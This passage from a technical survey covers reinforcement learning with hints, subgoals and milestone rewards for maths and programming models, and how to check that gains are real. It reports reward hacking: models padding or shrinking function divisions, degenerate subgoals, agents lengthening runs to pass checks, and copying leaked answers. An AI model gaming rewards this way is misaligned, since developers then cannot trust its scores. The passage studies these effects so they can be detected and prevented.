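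With three levels of hints available, Llama still failed every attempt at 30.0% of the problems, compared with 40.2% under ordinary GRPO.

These comparisons favor the new methods in one respect, because neither gave ordinary GRPO the extra computation that the new methods used. HiLL can make 32 additional attempts at a problem, and its steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's on Llama. Both studies also report the best of several checkpoints, chosen by benchmark score, so differences of a point are less certain.

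In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) later found the same order with other models. They ran several methods themselves and measured pass@8 on four sets of competition problems. QuestA, an older method, puts the first half of the solution in every training prompt.

| Model | GRPO | QuestA | SAGE | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.7 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
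| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.5 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.0 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.3 | 29.7 | 31.6 | 33.0 |

The gains are in pass@8, so they reflect more than solving the same problems more reliably on the first try. Constant help was the least effective kind of hint, and on both Qwen models it was worse than no hints.

### What hint reliance guarantees

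Xia and colleagues justify the penalty with a mathematical bound. Let a be the model's success rate with the hint and u its success rate without. The probability of writing a particular correct attempt y is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that take this form:

π(y | x, h) = a × A(y)

π(y | x) = u × U(y)

A(y) is the share of y among successes with the hint, and U(y) its share among successes without. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the reliance of y:

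ρ(y) = log(a / u) + log(A(y) / U(y))

Now average over the successes with the hint, and call the average reliance R:

R = log(a / u) + sum over y of A(y) log(A(y) / U(y))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative. So R is at least log(a / u), which rearranges to

u ≥ a × exp(−R)

If a model succeeds half the time with a hint and its average reliance is 2, its success rate without the hint is at least 0.5 × e⁻² ≈ 0.068. At that rate, about two thirds of unaided groups of 16 would be mixed. If the reliance is 10 instead, the bound falls to about 0.00002, and at that rate roughly one group in 2,750 would be mixed.

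The bound can also be far too low. Suppose that without a hint, a model solves a problem 10% of the time by one method and almost never by another, and the hint steers it to the second method. Reliance will be high, although the model can solve the problem without the hint.

On a hard problem, low reliance is impossible if the hint works well. With an unaided success rate of 0.001 and an aided rate of 0.5, the same inequality requires R to be at least log(500), or about 6.2. For a given problem, the penalty therefore favours hints that help less often. In the two pairs of hints that Xia and colleagues print, the ones written with the penalty led to success in 13% of attempts, compared with 38% and 50% for the others.

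The bound is less useful for long attempts. If an attempt has 5,000 tokens and the hint makes each token 1% more likely on average, the total reliance is about 50. The bound is then around 10⁻²², which is correct but too low to be informative. HiLL avoids such numbers by dividing the reliance by the attempt's length, but the result is no longer a guaranteed bound. Here the reliance per token is 0.01, and using that in the formula would suggest an unaided success rate of at least 49.5%, even though the real rate could be one in a million.

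Even the exact bound applies only to the model before the update. It gives a minimum for how often that model succeeds without the hint, but it does not show that training on attempts made with the hint will raise that rate. The case for the penalty therefore rests on the experiments, where the penalty improved both models' scores without hints.

### Learning to follow the hint

With a hint in the prompt, the model is rewarded for solving the problem as presented, including by following instructions it will never see again. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* shows how this can look in practice. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a model that always had a worked line of reasoning in training with one that got it only after failing:

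| Training | Accuracy with the hint | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Hint every time | 95.2 | 33.6 |
| Hint only after failure | 93.8 | 38.4 |

The model that was always given the hint in training scored higher with help but lower without it. A developer who looked only at the training reward would therefore have chosen the model that was worse at solving problems without help.

Le, Hua and Chawla measured a similar gap on training problems. When models trained with QuestA no longer received hints, pass@8 fell by 27.3 points for the smaller Qwen model and 10.8 for the larger. A hint containing half the solution makes a problem easier for any model, so the gap alone does not prove that training did harm. On new problems, both models also scored below models trained with ordinary GRPO, which is stronger evidence of harm.

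Withdrawing the hints during training reduces the damage. Fang and colleagues removed them one step at a time, starting with the least important, until the model had none. This gave the 62.6% reported above, while keeping the hints throughout gave 60.8%.

Le, Hua and Chawla instead try to keep the hint's effect at test time. They train a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, to make the model answer as if it had a hint. They also train on equal numbers of attempts with and without hints. On training problems, the vector recovered about half of what the model lost when the hint was removed. The larger Qwen model's pass@8 on the competition problems was 55.8% with the vector. This fell to 51.3% without it, less than a point above ordinary GRPO.

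Hints can also change how a model writes. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes training models on reasoning with a tutor's hints inserted. Models trained on more hints wrote hints to themselves more often at test time and also repeated themselves more. A model trained without hints wrote none in 1,440 samples. The self-written hints were highly predictable, which suggests the models had partly memorized the tutor's phrasing.

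### Leaked answers

A hint can also reveal the answer. In mathematics, the checker usually tests only the final answer, so a model can copy it from the hint and earn full reward with faulty reasoning. Both SAGE and HiLL forbid hints that reveal the answer in their instructions, and HiLL also penalizes them.

One hint that Xia and colleagues print as an example of conceptual guidance still nearly gives away the answer. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint points to a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and says that the result is just above 25. The answer is exactly 25, since the diagonal is √(23² + 96) = √625.

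The reliance penalty is poorly suited to catching such leaks. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens that it could have written anyway, followed by an answer that the hint made 1,000 times as likely. The total reliance is log(1,000), or about 6.9, but the average per token is only 0.0035, so the hint's score falls by about 1%.

A program is harder to leak by accident than a numerical answer, because a single number does not pass a set of tests. A hint can still give away the solution if it contains the code or the decisive rule. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for a mentor model to read a student's program and write a short instruction without any code. But a ban on code would not stop the update-rule hint in the first table, which gives the whole algorithm in an English sentence.

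Pass@k without hints helps show what the model has learned. If hints are teaching it to solve a problem, unaided pass@128 may rise while pass@1 is still close to zero, and ordinary training can then build on the rare successes. If the model is only following hints, aided success rises while unaided pass@k stays flat even for large k. Leaked answers can produce the same result. If the model memorizes them, they can also raise unaided pass@k on the training problems without improving it on new ones, so unaided pass@k needs to be measured on both.

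### Do hints help with code?

In the most detailed test on code, hints sped up learning of the training problems but not of others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 Codeforces problems with a binary reward. They added pseudocode to the prompt in some runs and a statement of the key idea in others. They then tested the model on the same problems, on versions with a new story but the same solution, and on different problems. The table gives pass@1.

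| Training | Steps | Training problems | Same problems, new story | Other problems of the same type | Unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| GRPO | 60 | 41 | 32 | 24 | 29 |
| GRPO | 170 | 60 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| GRPO with the key idea | 60 | 60 | 35 | 22 | 29 |
| GRPO with pseudocode | 70 | 60 | 38 | 23 | 27 |

With hints, the model reached 60% on the training problems in well under half the steps the GRPO model needed. At that point it did about as well as the GRPO model on the retold problems, so it had learned more than the original wording. But it scored 6 to 11 points lower on different problems. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that hints speed up learning but make it narrower.

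The comparison matches the models by score on the training problems, which gives ordinary GRPO 100 more training steps. After 60 steps each, GRPO and the key-idea version scored almost the same on other problems, so the hints may have saved time on the training problems without hurting performance on others. But longer training with hints did not close the whole gap. After 110 steps with the key idea, the model scored 21% on other problems of the same type, compared with 33% for GRPO after 120 steps. Both scored 30% on unrelated problems.

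Fang and colleagues report that their method, which gradually withdraws the hints, also carries over from mathematics to code. Le, Hua and Chawla trained their models only on mathematics and tested them on LiveCodeBench. Adding the steering vector raised pass@8 by 1.5 to 3.0 points, but they give no LiveCodeBench score for ordinary GRPO.

None of these experiments trained a model on programming problems it could not solve. Before training, the method of Fang and colleagues removes problems with no successful attempt, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues kept only those with at least one success in a few tries. Their results show what hints do when the model already has some signal to learn from. The experiments did not test whether a written hint can help a model that never solves a hard programming problem reach its first full pass without help.

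## Splitting a hard problem into subgoals

A subgoal is a smaller task that the model has to complete itself and that a computer can check, whereas a prefix or a hint gives the model part of the solution. If the model sometimes completes the smaller task, training can start with that task.

Whether this helps with the whole problem depends on how useful the piece is as a step toward solving it. The table shows three ways to split the problem of finding the largest sum of consecutive entries.

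| Who sets the subgoal | Example | How a computer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Solve the problem for lists of up to 1,000 numbers | Runs the program on tests of that size |
| A reference solution | Find the largest sum that ends at each entry | Compares the answers with values from the reference solution |
| The model | Write a function that updates the running sum | Runs complete programs that contain the function |

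Brute force can find the largest sum of consecutive entries in a list of 1,000 numbers, which has only about 500,000 combinations of start and end. A model could therefore master this subgoal without getting any closer to the algorithm it needs for 200,000 numbers. Computing the largest sum ending at each entry is a better subgoal because the fast algorithm keeps track of that quantity, but only someone who knows the solution would think of asking for it.

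### Contest subtasks as separate problems

Olympiad problems come divided into subtasks, and the scoring schemes described earlier give a single program points for each subtask it passes. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, instead turned every subtask of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics into a separate problem. The contest had six problems with 2 to 12 subtasks each. For each subtask, they removed everything in the statement about the other subtasks, then ran the model's programs through the official graders with the official time and memory limits.

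They used these problems only to test models. In training, separating the subtasks would change which attempts GRPO compares. When one program is scored on all the subtasks, the update can favour brute force over a failed attempt at the right algorithm. If the subtasks are separate problems, brute force earns 1 on the short version and 0 on the full one, and attempts at the two versions are never in the same group. Once every attempt at the short version succeeds, their advantages are all zero, so their rewards no longer affect the update.

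However, the model must still pass every test on the full version a first time, which will happen only if skills from the smaller versions carry over. Practice on easy versions could even make this less likely, since Qu and colleagues found interference between easy and hard problems.

### Practice on a related family of problems

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of carry-over with the HAS problems from their invented programming language. The model had failed these problems 128 times in a row. It learned to solve them either with partial credit at the start of training or by training in stages on easier families of problems.

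The model first trained on three basic families, then on either REGEX, the family about repeating patterns, or COMPR, and finally on HAS. COMPR treats the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0. A problem might involve checking whether that number is at least 27.

The model learned to solve nearly all the HAS problems after practice on REGEX, but its pass rate stayed low after practice on COMPR. Difficulty doesn't explain the result, because REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult for the four models Sun and colleagues had tested on them. They attribute it to structure, since REGEX and HAS both require a program to detect patterns of colours, while COMPR is about numbers.

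This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result and is based on one pair of families. A developer would find it hard to predict which family will help with a given contest problem, and Sun and colleagues caution that a suitable one may not exist. Before the last stage, the developer can check by sampling 128 attempts at the target problems. If the model still has no full passes, training on the intermediate family probably hasn't prepared it to solve them.

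### Subproblems from a reference solution

A reference solution contains intermediate results that can serve as subgoals. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use them in SCRL, a method for mathematics described in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*. A language model reads the solution to a hard problem and writes four subproblems of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. A program can check the answer to each one. The model being trained sees all four at once and answers them in order in a single rollout, putting tags around each answer.

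The earlier problem about number bases could become:

1. What number does the numeral 97 stand for in base b? (9b + 7)
2. By how much does nine times the numeral 17 exceed the numeral 97? (56)
3. Which divisors of 56 are greater than 16? (28 and 56)
4. In which bases above 9 does the numeral 17 divide the numeral 97? (21 and 49)

The model doesn't see the answers in brackets, so it has to work out every step. But the questions still reveal the plan. Question 2 specifies which subtraction to perform, and that was the decisive step in the most detailed hint for this problem.

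SCRL credits each answer separately, up to the first mistake. If answers 1, 2 and 4 are right and 3 is wrong, it changes the rewards from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0). It then computes the advantages for each question by comparing the rollouts' rewards on that question. The table shows this calculation for a group of four rollouts.

| Right answers | Rewards after the rule | Advantage, question 1 | Question 2 | Questions 3 and 4 |
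|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.73 | −1 | 0 |

Each answer's advantage applies only to the tokens of that answer. Without the rule, the rollout in the top row would get +1.73 for its answer to question 4, although that answer may have been a guess. The rule removes this incentive to skip ahead, but it also gives no credit for a correct final answer reached by a different route, and one badly worded subproblem blocks the credit for everything after it. To keep the model used to the original format, half the rollouts get only the original problem and ordinary GRPO. In those rollouts, a correct answer reached by a different route can still earn credit.

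After training on 1,024 hard competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 30.9% after ordinary GRPO. The gain was smaller for the 14-billion-parameter version (38.3% versus 36.4%) and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (16.4% versus 15.7%).

To find out where the gain came from, Jiang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model in other ways. These are averages over five of the benchmarks:

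| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the 1,024 problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2 |
| GRPO on the 4,096 subproblems as separate problems | 41.7 |
| All four subproblems in the prompt, reward only for the last answer | 43.9 |
| Credit for each answer, without the rule | 41.9 |
| SCRL | 44.2 |

Nearly all the gain remained when only the last answer earned reward. In that version the subproblems serve only as a hint, so most of the benefit seems to come from the plan they reveal. Giving the subproblems separate credit added 0.3 points with the rule and lowered the score by two points without it. In these results separate credit plays a small role at best, although Jiang and colleagues present it as essential.

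Treating the subproblems as separate problems, much like the contest subtasks, gained only 1.4 points over ordinary GRPO. In this setup, the model never had to connect one step to the next. Its rollouts were also about half as long as SCRL's, averaging 905 tokens compared with 1,752, so SCRL used more computation per rollout.

The subproblems don't have to come from a strong model. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote them in place of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, the average was still 43.0%. Both models were given the reference solution, though, so they only had to split it, not solve the problem themselves. Using fewer subproblems helped less, with averages of 41.8% for two and 42.8% for three.

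For programming, a developer would need intermediate results that a judge can check, such as a list of the largest sum ending at each entry. Unlike in *StepCoder*, the model would have to write every part itself.

### Letting the model divide the program

If there is no reference solution, the model has to choose the subgoals itself. Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, train a model to divide a program into functions, which are named pieces of code that other code can call. An attempt has three steps:

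1. The model writes a division of the problem. This is a list of functions, each with a name, the types of its inputs and output, and a short description of what it should do. The functions contain no code yet.
2. In separate calls, the model writes several versions of each function. It sees the problem and the whole division, but not the code of the other functions.
3. A computer builds complete programs by combining one version of each function, and runs them on the tests.

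Splitting a problem into 4 functions and generating 8 versions of each takes 4 × 8 + 1 = 33 model calls and gives 8⁴ = 4,096 programs. In general, n functions with k versions each take nk + 1 calls and give kⁿ programs.

To see what this gains, suppose the model gets each of the four functions right 20% of the time, whether it writes them separately or as parts of a whole program. A whole program then works with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and 33 independent attempts contain a success only 5% of the time. With recombination, some program works as long as each function has at least one good version among its eight:

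(1 − 0.8⁸)⁴ ≈ 0.48

The 4,096 programs share the same 32 pieces of code, so they are far from independent, and about 400 independent programs would give the same chance of success. But the model writes much less than it would for 400 whole programs, since functions are short. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt of this kind took about 4,000 tokens, the same as seven whole programs from the same model trained with GRPO.

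### Giving credit to a function

The tests judge only complete programs, so no function gets a verdict of its own. But each version of a function appears in many programs, and comparing the programs with and without it shows how much it contributes. Decugis and colleagues define its advantage as

f(rewards of all programs) − f(rewards of the programs without this version)

where f summarizes a set of m rewards in one number:

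f(r_1, …, r_m) = β log[(e^(r_1/β) + … + e^(r_m/β)) / m]

When β is large, f is close to the average reward, and it approaches the highest reward as β falls toward zero. The value chosen for Qwen2.5-7B was β = 0.07.

Two functions with two versions each can be combined into four programs. The table gives the advantages for the two versions of either function if only the program with version 1 of both passes.

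| Choice of f | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| β = 0.07 | +0.90 | −0.05 |
| Highest reward | +1 | 0 |

With β = 0.07, the update mainly reinforces the versions that worked and hardly penalizes the others, so the model keeps writing varied versions. Using the highest reward would take this further, but it fails when two versions of a function both work. Removing either one still leaves a program that passes, so neither would get any credit. With β = 0.07 and two good versions out of eight, each gets about +0.04.

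Divisions get credit in the same way. The model writes eight alternative divisions of each problem into functions. The advantage of each division is the score of all the resulting programs minus the score when the programs from that division are left out. Training first improves the divisions while a fixed copy of the model writes the functions, then improves the functions while a fixed copy writes the divisions. When Decugis and colleagues trained both at once, the outputs lost their variety.

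If no combination passes every test, all the advantages are zero, as in ordinary GRPO, so this method doesn't reward partial progress. It only makes a first full pass more likely, by trying many more programs for the same number of tokens.

### Results for different token budgets

Decugis and colleagues compared their method with others by counting the problems each model solved within a fixed number of generated tokens. The table gives the share of 279 LiveCodeBench problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B. "Pass@8 training" uses the pass@k reward described earlier, with k = 8.

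| Tokens per problem | GRPO | Pass@8 training | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Dividing the program clearly hurts performance on a small budget and modestly improves it on a large one. At 500,000 tokens, the lead over pass@8 training is two points, or about six problems. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, the model did worse after training than before, when it could already solve many of them without dividing the program.

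Counting only tokens also favours DecompRL, because it leaves out the work of running the programs. With 500,000 tokens, the GRPO model writes about 900 programs, while DecompRL can divide the problem about 125 times and test up to 4,096 combinations for each division, or roughly half a million programs. Testing more programs also increases the chance that a wrong one passes weak tests.

During training, the method needed about 4,000 tokens to produce 512 programs, compared with 198,000 for writing them whole. But running the programs took far longer than writing them, so total processing time fell only from 14,000 to 11,900 seconds. When many processors ran programs in parallel, training was 1.3 to 3.6 times as fast as with whole programs.

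The benefit depends on training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.0% of problems by dividing them, at a budget of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 14.0% for the usual way of writing programs. After training, it solved 18.0%. Decugis and colleagues suggest using the method to find solutions to hard problems and then training another model on those solutions, though they did not test this. They don't recommend it as a replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning. A program found by dividing a problem could also serve as the reference solution needed for prefixes and hints.

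### Trivial divisions and parts that don't fit

A model that chooses its own subgoals can pick ones that simplify its work without making the problem easier to solve. In DecompRL, the model divided problems into fewer functions as training went on. Functions written separately can be incompatible, so using fewer is safer. With only one function, the model is writing whole programs again, and recombination has no benefit.

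Decugis and colleagues regard this shrinking as reward hacking. They tried paying a bonus for larger divisions, but the model hacked that too. One of their sample divisions, from a trained model, shows how easy it is to pad a division. It splits a short problem about binary numbers into six functions, including one called "main", which the model describes as "a placeholder for any additional logic". Eight versions of an unused function multiply the number of programs by eight, but none of the extra programs behaves differently. (Decugis and colleagues write in one place that a lower β delays the shrinking and in another that it speeds it up.)

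In DecompRL, a trivial division at least earns nothing unless some program passes every test. Trivial divisions are a worse problem when the reward depends on how well a subgoal suits the next model. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, using small models and simple languages for manipulating lists. Each task consists of example inputs and outputs. One model, the divider, proposes the list that the next line of the program should produce, and another, the solver, writes that line.

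In one example, the program must turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. It can do this by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them, so a good first subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A divider that only imitates reference subgoals might propose [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, but no single operation in the language produces this list from the input. The input contains 1 twice, and this subgoal replaces one with 0 and the other with −1.

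To avoid such subgoals, Zenkner and colleagues also reward the divider according to how likely the solver is to write the correct next line given the subgoal. The solver doesn't change. The table gives results in percent for Deepcoder, one of the languages.

| Training of the divider | Subgoals that match the reference | Correct lines from the solver | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.2 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
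| Imitation and solver feedback | 31.7 | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| Solver feedback only | 2–9 | 58–60 | Under 20 |

(The middle two figures in the last row come from training tasks, and that row's test result from a single run.)

With solver feedback alone, the divider learned to produce degenerate subgoals, which made little sense as steps towards a solution but led the solver to the correct line in more than half the training steps. The reward rose during training, yet the two models solved few new tasks. Having the divider continue to imitate the reference subgoals prevented this, because imitation kept it close to sensible steps while the feedback favoured those the solver could handle.

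When given the reference subgoals directly, the solver completed 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks, more than with any trained divider. But the reference subgoals were not always the best choice. Out of 2,000 tasks, including some with longer programs, the solver completed an average of 63 with subgoals from the divider that had both kinds of training but not with the reference subgoals. The approach also helped Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 69 of 200 tasks, compared with 61 after the same amount of imitation alone, though this was again a single run.

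Good subgoals can also produce parts that work separately but fail when combined. For example, one function might return positions counted from 0 while another expects them counted from 1. Each function matches its own description and could pass its own tests.

Decugis and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 20 divisions that had produced at least one passing program and called a version of a function good if it appeared in a passing program. Of the programs made up entirely of good versions, 859 passed and 34 failed, and all the failures came from three of the divisions. Mismatches therefore seem rare, at about 4%. But the sample leaves out every division with no passing program, and mismatched functions may be one reason those failed. The complete program still has to pass its own tests, even if a developer has written tests for the parts.

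### Milestones for agents on long tasks

Subgoals matter more when an attempt is long. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests 17 leading models as agents on command-line tasks. The average run took 89 minutes. Many runs made real progress but did not finish, often because they ran out of time, and a binary reward gives no credit for that progress.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, give credit for milestones in repairing software. They measure progress after every step as

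0.05 × F + 0.2 × (T − 0.1 × D − 0.5 × B)

where

- F is the share of relevant files the agent has found. A file counts as 0.2 if its name has come up in a search and as 1 if the agent has read it.
- T is the share of the failing tests that now pass.
- B is the share of previously passing tests that now fail.
- D is 1 if any such test fails and 0 otherwise.

The relevant files come from the reference patch or from notes in the training data. Each step earns the change in progress it causes. Suppose a task has two relevant files, four failing tests and 100 passing ones:

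| Step | Progress afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Read one relevant file | 0.025 | +0.025 |
| Read it again | 0.025 | 0 |
| Fix two tests but break five others | 0.100 | +0.075 |
| Repair the five | 0.125 | +0.025 |
| Fix the other two | 0.225 | +0.100 |

An agent can't gain reward by rereading files, or by breaking tests and then repairing them. A step also gets some credit for progress made soon after it, so a search that leads to a good edit gets credit. This slightly reduces the penalty for breaking a test that the next step repairs, but the penalty remains large.

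Cui and colleagues took the idea of rewarding changes from the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here because Cui and colleagues don't deduct the final progress at the end, so the milestones work much like partial credit with a small weight. When every attempt at a task fails, the milestones are the only reward, and fixing an easy test earns it whether or not the fix leads towards a full repair.

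The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four attempts.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 33.9 |
| Same method without milestones | 59.4 | 34.7 |
| Milestones for files only | 60.7 | 35.8 |
| Milestones for tests only | 62.0 | 38.0 |
| Both | 63.8 | 39.3 |

Milestones added between four and five points on each benchmark, and most of that gain came from the tests. The agent also needed fewer steps, about 82 per task on SWE-bench Verified compared with 114 after GRPO. Giving either kind of milestone too much weight lowered the scores, and overweighting the tests lowered them more.

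Running the tests after every edit could slow training. To avoid this, Cui and colleagues repeat each edit in a copy of the project and run the tests there while the agent keeps working. This added only about two seconds to attempts in which the model spent more than five minutes writing.

A simpler approach is to count the requirements an agent has met by the end. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks whose tests consist of separate checks. The reward for every task is the number of checks passed divided by 20, so an agent that passes 10 of 20 checks on a large task gets 0.5, while one that passes all 4 on a small task gets 0.2. They chose a fixed divisor because their harder tasks have more checks, and each check is meant to represent a similar amount of work. The divisor affects training because they use PPO with one attempt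 per task. Under standard GRPO, dividing by 20 or by the task's own number of checks would give the same advantages.

The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. In an earlier run with a binary reward, the score rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but that run also used different training tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained second model for estimating rewards, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

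Yang and colleagues also saw an agent collecting subgoals for their own sake. Attempts by a 27-billion-parameter model kept getting longer as the agent tried to pass more checks. This did not happen with the larger model, where they watched the number of steps closely. To prevent reward hacking, they mainly relied on a language model to review the tasks before training and reject those with leaked tests, shortcuts or checks too weak to confirm that the agent had met the goal.

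Some tasks have no tests for intermediate progress. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trains a second model to estimate how much progress a website-using agent has made. This makes it possible to reward milestones without tests, but the reward is only as reliable as the estimate.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, have the model assess itself, but limit what it can gain by doing so. Each kind of task has a fixed list of skills, such as collecting materials and interpreting results. After an attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on each skill and names the step that decided the outcome. The grades only divide the reward among the skills:

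share of skill k = R × (g_k − 1) / [(g_1 − 1) + … + (g_K − 1)]

where R is the attempt's reward, g_k is the grade for skill k and K is the number of skills. The shares always add up to R, so the model can't raise its reward by grading itself generously.

Suppose two attempts both earn 0.4. One gets a 5 for collecting materials and a 1 for interpreting results, and the other gets the reverse. Ordinary GRPO gives both an advantage of zero. This method gives each attempt +0.2 for the skill it did well and −0.2 for the other. If the two skills count equally, these values would cancel if they were spread evenly over the whole attempt, so the method concentrates each value around the step that the model identified as decisive for that skill.

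Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method gained 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a text-based set of science tasks, and 9.8 on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely. On two question-answering and research benchmarks, the difference was within the noise. The method also lets the model retry failed attempts and learn from successful retries, so dividing the reward accounts for only part of these gains. None of the four benchmarks involves programming. If every attempt at a programming problem scored zero, there would be no reward for the grades to divide, so any signal would have to come from a successful retry.

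## Checking that a gain is real

Partial credit, hints and subgoals all make reward easier to earn, so reward can rise without the model solving more problems. To check for a real gain, a developer has to test the finished model on the original task and compare it with both the starting model and a model that had ordinary training. The table lists the checks in order, with the false conclusion each one prevents.

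| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Count only full passes | The model solves more problems, when it only passes more easy tests |
| Remove all hints and prefixes | The model can do alone what it does with help |
| Use problems that were not in training | The model has learned a skill, when it has memorized solutions |
| Score with held-out tests | The programs are correct, when they only satisfy the tests that set the reward |
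| Report pass@k for small and large k | The model can solve new problems, when it only solves the same ones more reliably |
| Give every method the same compute | The remedy works better, when it only had more attempts |
| Repeat the training with several seeds | The remedy caused a difference that came from chance |
| Count the initially hard problems separately | Hard problems improved, when only easier ones did |

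The final measurement should use neither partial credit nor hints, because models can learn shortcuts that earn partial credit and can come to rely on hints. It should also use problems the model wasn't trained on, because a model can improve on its training problems by memorizing them. After training on hard mathematics problems alone, Qu and colleagues' model barely improved on new ones. Old benchmarks may also have been in the starting model's pretraining text, so recent problems are safer.

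### Attempts, compute and repeated runs

If pass@1 rises while pass@128 stays flat, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve. If pass@128 rises too, the model can also solve more problems within 128 attempts. A fair comparison gives the starting model and the trained model the same number of attempts, k. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring mistake in which pass@k is reported for the trained model but the starting model gets far fewer attempts. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has a pass@8 of 83%, so comparing its pass@8 with an identical model's pass@1 could show a gain of 63 points. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against k for both models.

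Comparisons should also match training compute. If a method makes 32 extra attempts at every unsolved problem, the ordinary GRPO baseline should get the same total compute, counting any rollouts the method used to write hints or choose prefix lengths.

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives two different scores. In a study of fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation that the usual error bar covers. The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the spread s between seeds and the difference d that the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

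n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

runs. With a spread of 5 points, that is 16 runs for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. With a spread of 1 point, about four runs are enough to detect a gain of 2 points. Most of the experiments on partial credit and hints used one run per method, so differences of a point or two between them settle little.

### Progress on the hard problems

An average can rise without any progress on the problems the remedy was meant for. Suppose a benchmark has 400 problems that the starting model sometimes solves and 100 that it never does:

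| Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 400 easier | 50% | 60% |
| 100 hard | 0% | 0% |
| All 500 | 40% | 48% |

The overall score rises by eight points, and the hard problems contribute nothing to it.

Training runs differ in whether hard problems improve. *DRIVE* (2025) grouped 175 LeetCode problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts, and the low-accuracy groups stagnated in ordinary training. *PRISM* (2026) reports steady progress on programming problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times, but those were training problems, and 16 failures don't rule out a solve rate as high as 17%. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) studied code for hardware design. Solve rates rose most, on average, for problems that the starting model solved less than 20% of the time, yet 10 of the 156 problems were never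 solved. The average for a hard group can therefore rise while some problems in it make no progress.

Choosing the hard problems because the starting model failed them also creates an apparent gain. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems per attempt, and training doesn't change this. With 16 attempts at each problem, the starting model solves about 15 and fails the other 85. With 16 new attempts, the trained model solves about 13 of those 85, which then look newly solved. But about 13 of the 15 problems solved earlier now go unsolved, so a developer who also counted these losses would see no net gain.

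The bias also works in the other direction, when problems are chosen because a model solved them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines eight mathematics problems that one version of a model had solved within 16 attempts and two other versions had not. The successful version got 9.4% of those attempts right, but only 3.6% when it made 256 attempts at each problem. The safest procedure is to choose the hard problems with one set of attempts and then measure every model, including the starting one, with fresh attempts.

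### How many wrong programs pass?

None of this helps if the tests accept wrong programs. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured how often that happens by submitting programs to the original contest judges or running them on official tests. For each set of tests, they report precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that pass. The table gives the precision for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct at four levels of problem difficulty. HardTests is their own collection.

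| Tests | Easiest | Second level | Third level | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
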